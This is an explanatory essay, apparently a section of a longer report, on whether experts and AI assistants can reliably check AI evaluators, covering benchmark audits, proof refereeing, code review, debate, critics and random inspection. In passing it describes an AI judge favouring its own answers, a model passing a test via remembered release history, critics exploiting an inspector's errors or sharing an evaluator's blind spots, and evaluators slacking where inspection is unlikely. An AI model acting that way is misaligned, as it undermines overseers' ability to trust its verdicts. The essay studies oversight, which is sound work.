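SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. An AI model must fix a bug from a written description, and hidden tests check the fix. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to filter out unfair tests and unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems. At least 59.4 percent of those problems had serious faults. In one case, a solution would fail unless it contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned.

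OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests can make a model fail repeatedly, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But even if the other 362 problems were flawless, about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the 500, got past three expert reviewers. The selection also makes it harder to find tests that accept incorrect code, because models would appear to solve those problems.

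The audit also found something close to a model predicting what its inspector would check. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it knew of the parameter from the software's release history, and this knowledge allowed it to pass.

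OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public problems for closer review. AI agents investigated the flagged problems, and a researcher then made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged problem and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 are broken. The 445 problems that the filter did not flag may include others.

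These are all faults in answer keys and tests, not mistaken verdicts on a particular piece of AI work. Writing a test that is fair to every possible solution is arguably harder than judging a single solution. Neither SWE-bench audit examined a random sample. The faults still matter for oversight because developers use such keys and tests as trusted reports, and expert approval did not make them reliable.

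### Experts judging AI output directly

The clearest evidence that experts can judge AI work comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

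The human reviewers made specific objections. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would be useful, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent appeared to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied. AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms but mixed them with many minor ones.

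The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approaches to the questions. Both papers were bad, so the study provides no evidence of how often such reviewers reject good work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their AI reviewers may simply have been rejecting everything. Two rejections cannot rule this out for the human reviewers either, but the detailed reasons they gave make it unlikely. The human reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and produced better answers than the agents did, an advantage that an expert inspecting a more capable evaluator would not have.

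Peer review is usually much less consistent, even for papers written by people. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in each of which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the second would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers.

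How often the committees disagreed gives a rough estimate of their competence. If a quarter of the papers deserved acceptance and the committees made independent mistakes, each committee must have rejected about 32 percent of the good papers and accepted about 11 percent of the bad ones, which gives a *J* of 0.58. If the committees shared some mistakes, the true *J* was lower.

In mathematics, experts have checked AI work more systematically. The First Proof project collects research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how 30 specialists refereed 39 proofs from four AI systems. Two or three referees graded each proof without knowing which system had produced it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. For seven of the ten problems, at least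 one system's proof earned one of the top two grades.

A later paper, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), gives some idea of how often these referees agreed. It used their reports to test a method of checking proofs automatically, leaving out one system whose proofs contained many errors. Of the 29 or 30 proofs from the other three systems, it kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed, so they apparently disagreed on almost half. Of those 16 proofs, 13 were flawed and 3 were correct. Some of the disagreement may have been about grades rather than correctness, since several referees asked the editors where one grade ended and the next began.

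Many of the AI-written proofs were also hard to read. Abouzaid and colleagues report that they tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult ones. Some cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. A referee in a hurry could miss such errors, because most of what she checks will be correct. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct solutions were so strange or clunky that they took a mathematician hours to decipher. Abouzaid told him that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

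AI systems have improved quickly on such problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third batch, in October 2026, the best of five systems passed on nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra on seven. Passing was based on the average referee score and allowed for minor errors. The improvement makes the false pass rate harder to measure, because the better systems now produce few failed proofs to test referees on.

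Programmers who review code often disagree about what is good enough. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers, who did not know which patches were AI-written, also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written patches.

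If the projects were right to accept all 47, the maintainers' false alarm rate was 32 percent, and their *J* could not have been higher than 0.68. Because the sample was small, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. Many of the rejections seem to have been about finishing touches, because the maintainers thought about 85 percent of these patches were at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable. They also worked without their usual automated checks. The study gives no false pass rate, because nobody had independently established which AI patches were bad.

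METR allowed for this inconsistency by comparing AI patches with the 68 percent baseline. Even so, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the original problem.

METR also had the maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests. These patches covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing, and a patch can be wrong even if the test it fails is unfair.

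*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had specialists compare pairs of anonymous AI answers to questions from clinical practice. Three AI models made the same comparisons. They generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but ranked the others differently. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, average agreement with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers.

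That bias is a good reason to distrust GPT-5.5 as a judge of its own work. For the other two models, it is less clear who was right. The specialists' ratings are the study's gold standard, so every difference counts against the AI judge, even if the specialist was wrong.

### When experts and AI evaluators disagree

A more informative study would take cases where an expert and a strong AI evaluator disagree and settle them with a method more reliable than either. Such studies are rare, and the closest examples leave important gaps.

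The FrontierMath correction is probably the best of them. Mathematicians had approved the problems, but an AI-assisted review then flagged errors in about a third, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid even before the full human review. The final share of faulty problems was even higher. This suggests that the experts had been wrong in many of the disagreements and could recognise their mistakes once someone pointed them out. But Epoch AI did not publish the number of false flags. The exercise also fits Leike's point that confirming a reported bug is much easier than finding it, but it doesn't show that an expert could have confirmed an AI evaluator's claim that a problem had no errors.

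The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro also allow a comparison, although a researcher made the final decision in the AI-assisted one. The engineers counted 49 more broken problems than the AI-assisted review, and they chose tests that check too little as the main fault more than twice as often (9.4 percent of the benchmark against 4.1 percent). OpenAI concludes that the AI-assisted review was conservative. That may be right, but OpenAI reports no separate check of how many of the additional problems were really broken.

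*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) comes closer to formal adjudication. It examines hallucination detection, the task of deciding whether an AI-written text contains unsupported claims. When a dataset's label and the verdicts of two AI models did not all match, the case could go to two human adjudicators, up to a limit of 100 cases. They judged each case separately, then discussed it with the earlier verdicts available. However, the adjudicators were two of the study's own authors, both computer scientists with no experience in the subjects the texts covered. In a specialist field, there would be little reason to trust such adjudicators over the original expert.

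Studies that only adjudicate disagreements also miss cases where the expert and the AI evaluator made the same mistake. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has a related limitation, since it discards the proofs on which referees disagreed. This gives it a cleaner standard for testing software, but the discarded proofs may well be the hardest to judge.

### Too little time or too little understanding

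An expert may miss a flaw because she didn't have time to find it or because she would not have recognised it. Random supervision mainly helps in the first case, because an expert who inspects one verdict in ten can spend ten times as long on it as she could if she checked them all.

Many of the benchmark faults look like the first kind. Any programmer who compares the description with the test can see that the name `get_annotation` is missing from the description. The later review had more people on each problem, and they knew where to look because a strong model kept failing it. OpenAI says finding these faults took several extensive rounds of human review. None of this suggests that the original engineers could not have understood the faults.

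The mathematical evidence is mixed. A proof that takes hours to decipher is mainly a problem of time, and the referees in the second batch had two days together to work on theirs. But Moskowitz reports that some solutions from the first batch were nearly impossible to vet, perhaps because of a lack of understanding, bad writing or both.

Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm reviewers before difficulty does, and they support this with data on code review. They studied public code from 224 organisations with AI projects, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes.

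These numbers are roughly what one would expect if reviewers did as much work as before. If a team writes 2.83 times as much code and receives the same number of comments, the rate per line falls to 35 percent of its previous level. The comparison is crude because it applies a median contributor's increase to all of the code.

Most changes still received some human review. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes without detected AI use, much as in early 2024. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor. For accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes per quarter, the share fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30 percent in the later period, or to about 40 percent counting only projects that were active throughout.

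The data support the claim that review is under strain, but they don't establish that volume is a bigger problem than difficulty, because they don't measure how well reviewers understood the code or how many flaws they missed. Comments could also have fallen because the code needed fewer corrections, or because AI reviewers had already caught the small mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues describe the decline only as suggestive of reduced attention.

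Their proposed remedy is to test understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research or development, such as a new training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it. The meeting is held at short notice and resembles a thesis defence. Participants may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one of them must understand each important aspect of the design, the software's behaviour and how the team reached its decisions. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already knows.

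If the team fails, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has corrected the deficiency. Repeated failures have wider consequences, including the withdrawal of earlier releases. The auditor chooses some work because it is important or looks risky, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some at random as well. They calculate that if a team would fail on a quarter of its work, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of catching at least one failure. If it would fail on only 5 percent, the same chance requires 90 audits.

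This is another form of random supervision, and the calculation again assumes that inspections are always accurate. If the auditor overlooked half of the failures, catching a team that deserved to fail a quarter of the time would take 35 audits instead of 17. If she wrongly failed 10 percent of competent explanations, a team that understood everything would still have an 83 percent chance of failing at least one of 17 audits. The proposal includes an appeal process, which should correct some of these mistakes.

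The auditor's task is probably easier than inspecting the AI system's work unaided, because she can ask follow-up questions of people in her own field. But a team could explain a design correctly and still have missed a flaw in it. And if AI systems produced work that nobody could understand, the audits would stop that work without showing whether it was any good. This policy is cautious but, like rejecting every obscure program, may have a high false alarm rate.

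Audits could also help distinguish a lack of time from a lack of understanding. A team that failed at first but passed after a few weeks of study was probably short of time, while one that still failed with all the time it wanted might be unable to understand the work. No laboratory has yet piloted the scheme, so there are no such results.

The two causes may also reinforce each other. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by AI models. They also cite randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) on developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly more efficient on average.

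These developers were learning something new, so the results may not carry over to specialists working on code they have known for years. But a specialist who supervises AI agents will often have to review unfamiliar code, which requires the same reading and debugging skills. If she delegates more because she is short of time, she may gradually become a less competent inspector, even if the AI systems stay the same.

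## Inspectors who rely on AI help

The FrontierMath corrections suggest that an expert who misses a flaw may still recognise it when somebody points it out. If an AI assistant can point out flaws, the expert's *J* could be much higher with help than without it, and several proposals for scalable oversight rely on this. But the assistant is an AI system, like the evaluator she is inspecting, and may miss the same flaws.

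### What the assistant does and what the expert still has to do

The simplest kind of help is a critique. After the evaluator passes a piece of code, a second AI system reads it and describes any flaw it finds. The evaluator then decides whether the critique is right, and may need to look at only a few lines to do so.

How much this helps depends on both of them. Let *α* and *β* be her error rates without help. Suppose the critic objects to a share *a* of bad work and a share *f* of good work. When she would otherwise have passed a piece, an objection changes her mind with probability *r* if it is correct and *w* if it is mistaken. If her errors and the critic's are independent, the critic's help changes *J* by

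*β·a·r − (1 − α)·f·w*.

The gain comes from bad work that she would have passed, and the loss from good work that she now rejects.

For example, suppose an expert catches 50 percent of an evaluator's flawed verdicts and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the sound ones, so her *J* is 0.4. An independent assistant catches 80 percent of the flawed verdicts and objects to 10 percent of the sound ones. If she accepts every objection, a flawed verdict gets through only when both miss it, which happens 10 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.2), so together they catch 90 percent. Their false alarm rate rises to 19 percent, which makes *J* 0.71. With one inspection in ten, the reward that makes careful work worthwhile falls from 25 to about 14.

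This is hardly better than the assistant's own *J* of 0.70. The expert contributes more if she can recognise mistaken objections. If she dismissed all of them, the false alarm rate would stay at 10 percent and *J* would be 0.80. If she accepted every objection, a critic that caught 80 percent of flawed verdicts but also objected to half of the sound ones would lower her *J* from 0.40 to 0.35.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector keeps looking for flaws herself. If she stops because she is relying on the assistant, the pair catches only the flaws the assistant catches.

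In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, or a critic challenges a proposer's answer, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method with an argument from the theory of computation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) retells the analogy behind it, which starts from problems in NP, where a proposed solution is quick to check. In a debate, each side also answers the other's best move, until the judge has only a small question left to settle. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

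The judge in this argument doesn't need to understand the whole problem, but she has to answer the last small question correctly. The argument also assumes that the honest debater can find the winning reply.

Recursive assistance, as in recursive reward modelling, divides the work into smaller questions and gives the expert help with each one. She still has to judge the pieces and decide whether together they support the original claim. Small pieces aren't necessarily easy to judge on their own. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 by William Saunders and colleagues in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

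### Early experiments with human judges

The evidence for critiques is fairly encouraging. In *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in AI-written code. The critics also invented problems, which is why *f* and *w* matter. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so a stronger assistant may only keep pace with a stronger evaluator.

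Results on debate have been less consistent. *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used questions about long passages that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Both papers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, wrong half of the time, and the judge can question the adviser. Judges were more accurate with debate. In the 2023 paper, when the adviser was human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

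It is unclear how far this carries over to inspection. In these experiments, a debater could help just by quoting a passage the judge could not otherwise see, but an expert inspecting code can usually see the code herself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard reading questions. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains or none.

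The comparison with consultancy may also make debate look more helpful than it is. An adviser in consultancy has to defend a wrong answer half of the time, so it is a particularly bad source of help, and a judge might do well just by ignoring it.

Explanations from a single AI system can also backfire. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues in which explanations made people faster but also led them to accept wrong but convincing answers.

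### A critic for an answer the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid both problems. A stronger AI model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic read the solution and said whether it agreed and why, so neither model had to defend an answer it had not chosen. A weaker model, which could see the full problem and solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for the same solution without a critic.

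The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Automatic tests or hidden answers showed which solutions were correct. The table gives the results for five pairs of models. The gain is in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the solution in a sample of its correct verdicts.

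| Proposer / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
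| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's false pass rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and its false alarm rate barely changed, so *J* rose by roughly 0.07 to 0.10, a useful but modest gain. An employer whose inspector's *J* rose from 0.6 to 0.7 could lower the reward by a seventh. The gain also depends on the judge's prompt. For the first pair, a simpler prompt improved the judge's performance on its own and cut the gain from adding a critic to 7.3 points.

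Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised what the critic said instead of checking it. Both conditions failed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

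Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs that benefited, the verdicts of judges who saw only this statement matched those of judges who saw the rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. A laboratory may therefore get most of the value of a debate from a single independent critique, which also takes less of the expert's time.

A human expert who inspects a very capable evaluator should easily meet the condition on the critic, since a strong AI critic may well be better than she is. She is less certain to check its objections. All the judges in this experiment were AI models, and a tired expert with a persuasive critic could easily end up like the judge in the fourth row.

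### Oversight across a growing gap

As AI systems improve, the gap in ability between them and the person at the top may widen. In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied the effect of this gap using four games that pit an overseer against the system it oversees: a debate, Mafia (in which players try to identify hidden opponents), a task about code with hidden backdoors, and a war game. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four at any fixed gap, and that success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

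Engels and colleagues measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent.

They also considered nested oversight, in which a weak overseer supervises a somewhat stronger system, which in turn supervises a still stronger one. The numbers here are illustrative and not theirs. Suppose an overseer can be 800 Elo points weaker than the system it supervises and still succeed half the time, because overseeing is much easier than escaping oversight. Suppose also that the chance of success follows the Elo formula and that every level has to succeed.

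| Levels of oversight | Success across a gap of 800 points | Success across a gap of 1,600 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% |
| 5 | 88% | 74% |
| 10 | 85% | 78% |

Adding levels of oversight helps at first because each overseer faces a smaller gap in ability. Adding too many does harm because oversight can fail at each level. The best achievable result also gets worse as the total gap grows. In the Calvo-Wellisz model, extra levels don't cause this harm because an inspection reveals the truth however able the worker is.

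It is unclear how far results from the games apply to expert inspection. Elo ratings require contests with a known winner, but a laboratory may never learn that its expert accepted an evaluator's flawed verdict. The ratings also don't measure how a human expert compares with an AI evaluator at judging proofs or code. Without that comparison, nobody can tell where the expert falls on such a curve.

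### Checks with known error rates

Zhang and colleagues take a more formal approach, asking when a person can safely accept a claim from an AI system far more capable than she is, without trusting the system or seeing how it works.

The running example is a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement it must meet, for instance that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. She then picks one at random, asks the system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if a single check fails.

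Two numbers describe each round. The first, *q*, is the highest probability with which a false claim can pass the check when she carries it out correctly. With *N* requirements, at least one of which fails, *q* is 1 − 1/*N*. The other, *c*, is the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a check that she bungles always passes, so a false claim passes a round with probability at most

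*1 − c·(1 − q)*.

Multiplying this bound over the rounds limits the chance that a false claim survives them all. The inspector fixes an acceptable risk *δ* in advance and accepts the claim once the product is at most *δ*. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most *δ*, even if the AI system adapts its answers to everything she has asked so far.

A hierarchy of evaluators needs this robust kind of competence. The bound covers every false claim and every way of disguising it, because it comes from the structure of the task and not from a test on ordinary work. The system cannot learn to exploit the inspector's habits if she chooses what to check at random, which is random supervision on the scale of a single document. She may also follow up anything suspicious, as long as she makes a random check with some fixed probability in each round.

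An inspector may need many random checks to find an error. If a schedule violates one of its 50 requirements, each random check has a 2 percent chance of finding the violation. Even an inspector who makes no mistakes needs 149 passed checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5 percent, so it would be quicker to check all 50 requirements. Random checks are worthwhile when each has a good chance of exposing a false claim.

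More rounds also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the AI system answers adequately 99 percent of the time and the expert checks each answer correctly 99 percent of the time, both will get through 20 rounds without a mistake only about two thirds of the time. Otherwise, a true claim may fail. Longer reviews therefore lower the false pass rate but raise the false alarm rate.

Zhang and colleagues use the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) to compare a complete check with several small ones. A person can redo the whole multiplication, which is exact but laborious, or make five of the random checks devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that, with the same total effort, the person does the full multiplication correctly about 94 percent of the time and each small check correctly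 about 99 percent of the time.

| | Full multiplication | Five random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest false pass rate | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Highest false alarm rate | 6.2% | 8.9% |
| Lowest *J* | 0.876 | 0.879 |

Zhang and colleagues set targets of at most 5 percent false passes and 10 percent false alarms, and only the five small checks meet them. But *J* is practically the same for both methods, so in this example dividing the work mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. The comparison also depends on how demanding each task is assumed to be. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, both of its error rates would be at most 3.4 percent, and it would be the better choice.

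Whoever applies the theory has to do the hardest part, which is to justify *q* for the task and *c* for the person. The value of *c* must hold even when the AI system words its answers to confuse her. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments as simulations, using a second AI model in place of people, on difficult science questions and other expert-level questions. Answers that this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

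Many arguments are also hard to divide into checks with a known *q*. A debater might present a long argument with a false step that its opponent cannot locate. The judge could check any single step, but nobody can tell her which one to check. Alignment researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator assigns each a probability, so the estimator can express doubt without finding the flaw. The method's guarantee depends on assumptions, including that small changes in these probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. These assumptions may not hold for expert judgment in messier fields.

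### Why good judging may not teach the right lesson

A developer who uses debate to train an evaluator wants the evaluator to learn to give correct answers, in addition to getting correct decisions about individual debates. Lechner and colleagues show that the evaluator may not learn this even if the judge always follows the right rule.

In the simplest example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. The proposer picks an answer and one of two arguments. If the argument is conclusive, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the responder says, and if it is inconclusive, the judge sides with the responder. A proposer that picks at random has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If the responder then agrees, the judge endorses the wrong answer. The proposer has won, so it has no reason to change and repeats the mistake in every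 later round.

The responder has no reason to object if it follows the usual aim in earlier theory, which is to minimise its losses in the worst case. In the worst case it loses every round whatever it says, so agreeing is as good a strategy as any. If it instead tries to minimise only the losses it could have avoided, it objects, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. But this aim can also fail. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, opposing debaters who pursue it can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

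Lechner and colleagues also allow for errors by the judge. In one of their examples, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average with a reliable judge, however long training lasts. If the judge gets *k* rounds wrong on average, the debaters make at least 1.5*k* mistakes. In worse cases, *k* misjudged rounds can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*, where *d* is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes under a perfect judge.

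The debate model tolerates errors much less well than the analysis by Rad and colleagues, whose checker scores answers directly and errs at random. In the debate model, the learner is given only the winner and has to work out both what is true and what the judge finds convincing. The examples are artificial and show only what can go wrong. Still, an expert's good record at judging debates would not by itself show that an evaluator trained on her judgments has learned to judge correctly.

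### When the assistant misses what the evaluator missed

Similarity between an inspector and a worker is a problem when the inspector has to notice a mistake, but not when the inspector only has to see whether the worker is absent. If an evaluator passes faulty code because it misunderstands how the code handles dates, an assistant built on the same model may well misunderstand it too.

Return to the expert who catches 50 percent of flawed verdicts and the assistant who catches 80 percent. Now suppose that in 60 percent of flawed cases, the assistant shares her blind spot and notices a flaw only if she would have noticed it anyway. In those cases the pair catches 50 percent, and in the others it still catches 90 percent. Overall it catches

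*0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66*,

or 66 percent. If she accepts every objection and the false alarm rate is still 19 percent, *J* is 0.47, hardly more than the 0.40 she managed without help. The necessary reward is 21, compared with 14 for an independent assistant.

On these assumptions, the assistant alone catches only 62 percent. If it caught 80 percent of the flawed verdicts she inspects, and she accepted its objections, the pair would catch at least 80 percent, however much their blind spots overlapped. So the main danger is that the 80 percent figure comes from tests on other flaws.

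This can easily happen, because the only flaws left for the expert to find in code the evaluator has passed are those the evaluator missed. Suppose the evaluator and the assistant each miss 20 percent of the flaws in ordinary code. If their mistakes are independent, the assistant catches 80 percent of the flaws the evaluator missed. If the assistant also misses three quarters of those flaws, it catches only 25 percent of them, and the expert and the assistant together catch 62.5 percent. If it missed all of the flaws the evaluator missed, it would give the expert no help in finding them.

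There is some evidence that AI models share mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. The experiment by Elasky and colleagues also suggests this. They list one model for both debating roles in each pair, so the critic appears to have been the same model as the proposer. When the critic erred, it mostly endorsed a wrong solution rather than inventing a flaw.

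But the same experiment is evidence against the strongest version of this worry. In three of the five pairs, the critic made the judge more accurate even though it was apparently the same model as the proposer. Models that solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems could tell whether a solution was correct 76 to 91 percent of the time. A model can evidently find some of its own mistakes when its task is to look for them.

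Shared mistakes are one form of a wider circularity. The assistant's advice is also an AI system's judgment, so somebody has to decide whether to trust it. If the expert cannot, she may turn to another assistant, but somebody then has to decide whether to trust that assistant's advice too. She could also inspect the assistant at random, but she would be relying on the same limited competence that made her need an assistant.

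Google DeepMind made a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) found that the argument assumed effective human oversight without providing evidence for it, including evidence that its layers would fail independently. The paper also warns of a circular dependence if AI systems help build the monitors and evaluators that later oversee AI systems, and notes that checking the evaluators leads to an infinite regress.

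These are the judgments of six reviewers who spent about a day a week on the task for three months and had little contact with the company. They did not measure how often different layers make the same mistake. But their point about the burden of proof seems right. A laboratory that counts several AI checks as several layers of protection should have to show that the checks don't all fail on the same cases.

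### Ways around the circularity

Using an assistant from a different developer may reduce the mistakes it shares with the evaluator, though different developers train on much of the same text. A weaker assistant can be the better choice if its mistakes are independent of the evaluator's. In the example with filtered flaws, an independent assistant that catches only 50 percent of flaws brings the pair to 75 percent, while the stronger assistant that resembles the evaluator brings it to 62.5 percent. A laboratory should therefore choose an assistant by how many of the evaluator's misses it catches. It can estimate this from flaws that the evaluator passed and that were later discovered, but this sample will not include flaws that everybody misses.

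Another option is to reward the assistant for finding faults in the evaluator's work. Elasky and colleagues' results on programming tasks suggest that the role matters, because a second adviser that also argued for its own solution did not produce the gains that a critic did. These opposed incentives should make it harder for the two systems to cover for each other, but they cannot help a critic notice a mistake that it doesn't understand.

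Inspection with an AI critic still depends on the expert's judgment. If a laboratory rewards the critic for every objection the expert accepts, it rewards convincing objections, whether or not they are correct. The critic can then exploit her predictable errors, just as an evaluator can, and she will reject sound verdicts more often. She therefore needs to be good at rejecting mistaken objections shaped to persuade her.

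The third reply is to make the assistant produce something the inspector can check herself. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that a weaker model could verify, and found that people with little time could check these solutions more easily too. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, the expert accepts a claim only after checks with a known chance of exposing a false one, so the assistant doesn't need to be independent or even honest, and could be a copy of the evaluator.

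This is the most convincing answer to the circularity where it applies. It suits schedules and matrix products, whose requirements someone can write down in advance. The complete list of requirements is much less clear for a claim that a large program has no security holes, or that an experiment supports its conclusion. If the expert needs an AI system to write that list, she has to trust the system not to leave anything out.

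## Checks that do not need an expert's verdict

When an expert cannot judge an evaluator's verdicts, her laboratory can still check the evaluator in other ways. It can inspect only the work she understands, plant items whose answers it knows, wait for the actual outcomes, have a computer check a formal proof, or compare evaluators with one another. Each method replaces the assumption that she is competent with another, often about what the evaluator can distinguish.

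### Inspecting only the work experts can check

Suppose the expert can reliably check 30 percent of an evaluator's verdicts, and her inspections cover 10 percent of all verdicts. She inspects only checkable verdicts, so she covers a third of them. If the evaluator cannot tell which verdicts are checkable, it faces a 10 percent risk of inspection on each one, and the reward of 10 from Qian's example keeps it careful on all of them. If it can tell, the risk is 33 percent on checkable verdicts and zero on the rest, so it has no reason to be careful on the other 70 percent, however large the reward.

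The evaluator doesn't have to be certain. If it correctly classifies 90 percent of checkable items and 90 percent of uncheckable ones, only 4.5 percent of the items it labels uncheckable are actually checkable. The risk on those items falls to 1.5 percent, and the necessary reward rises from 10 to 66.

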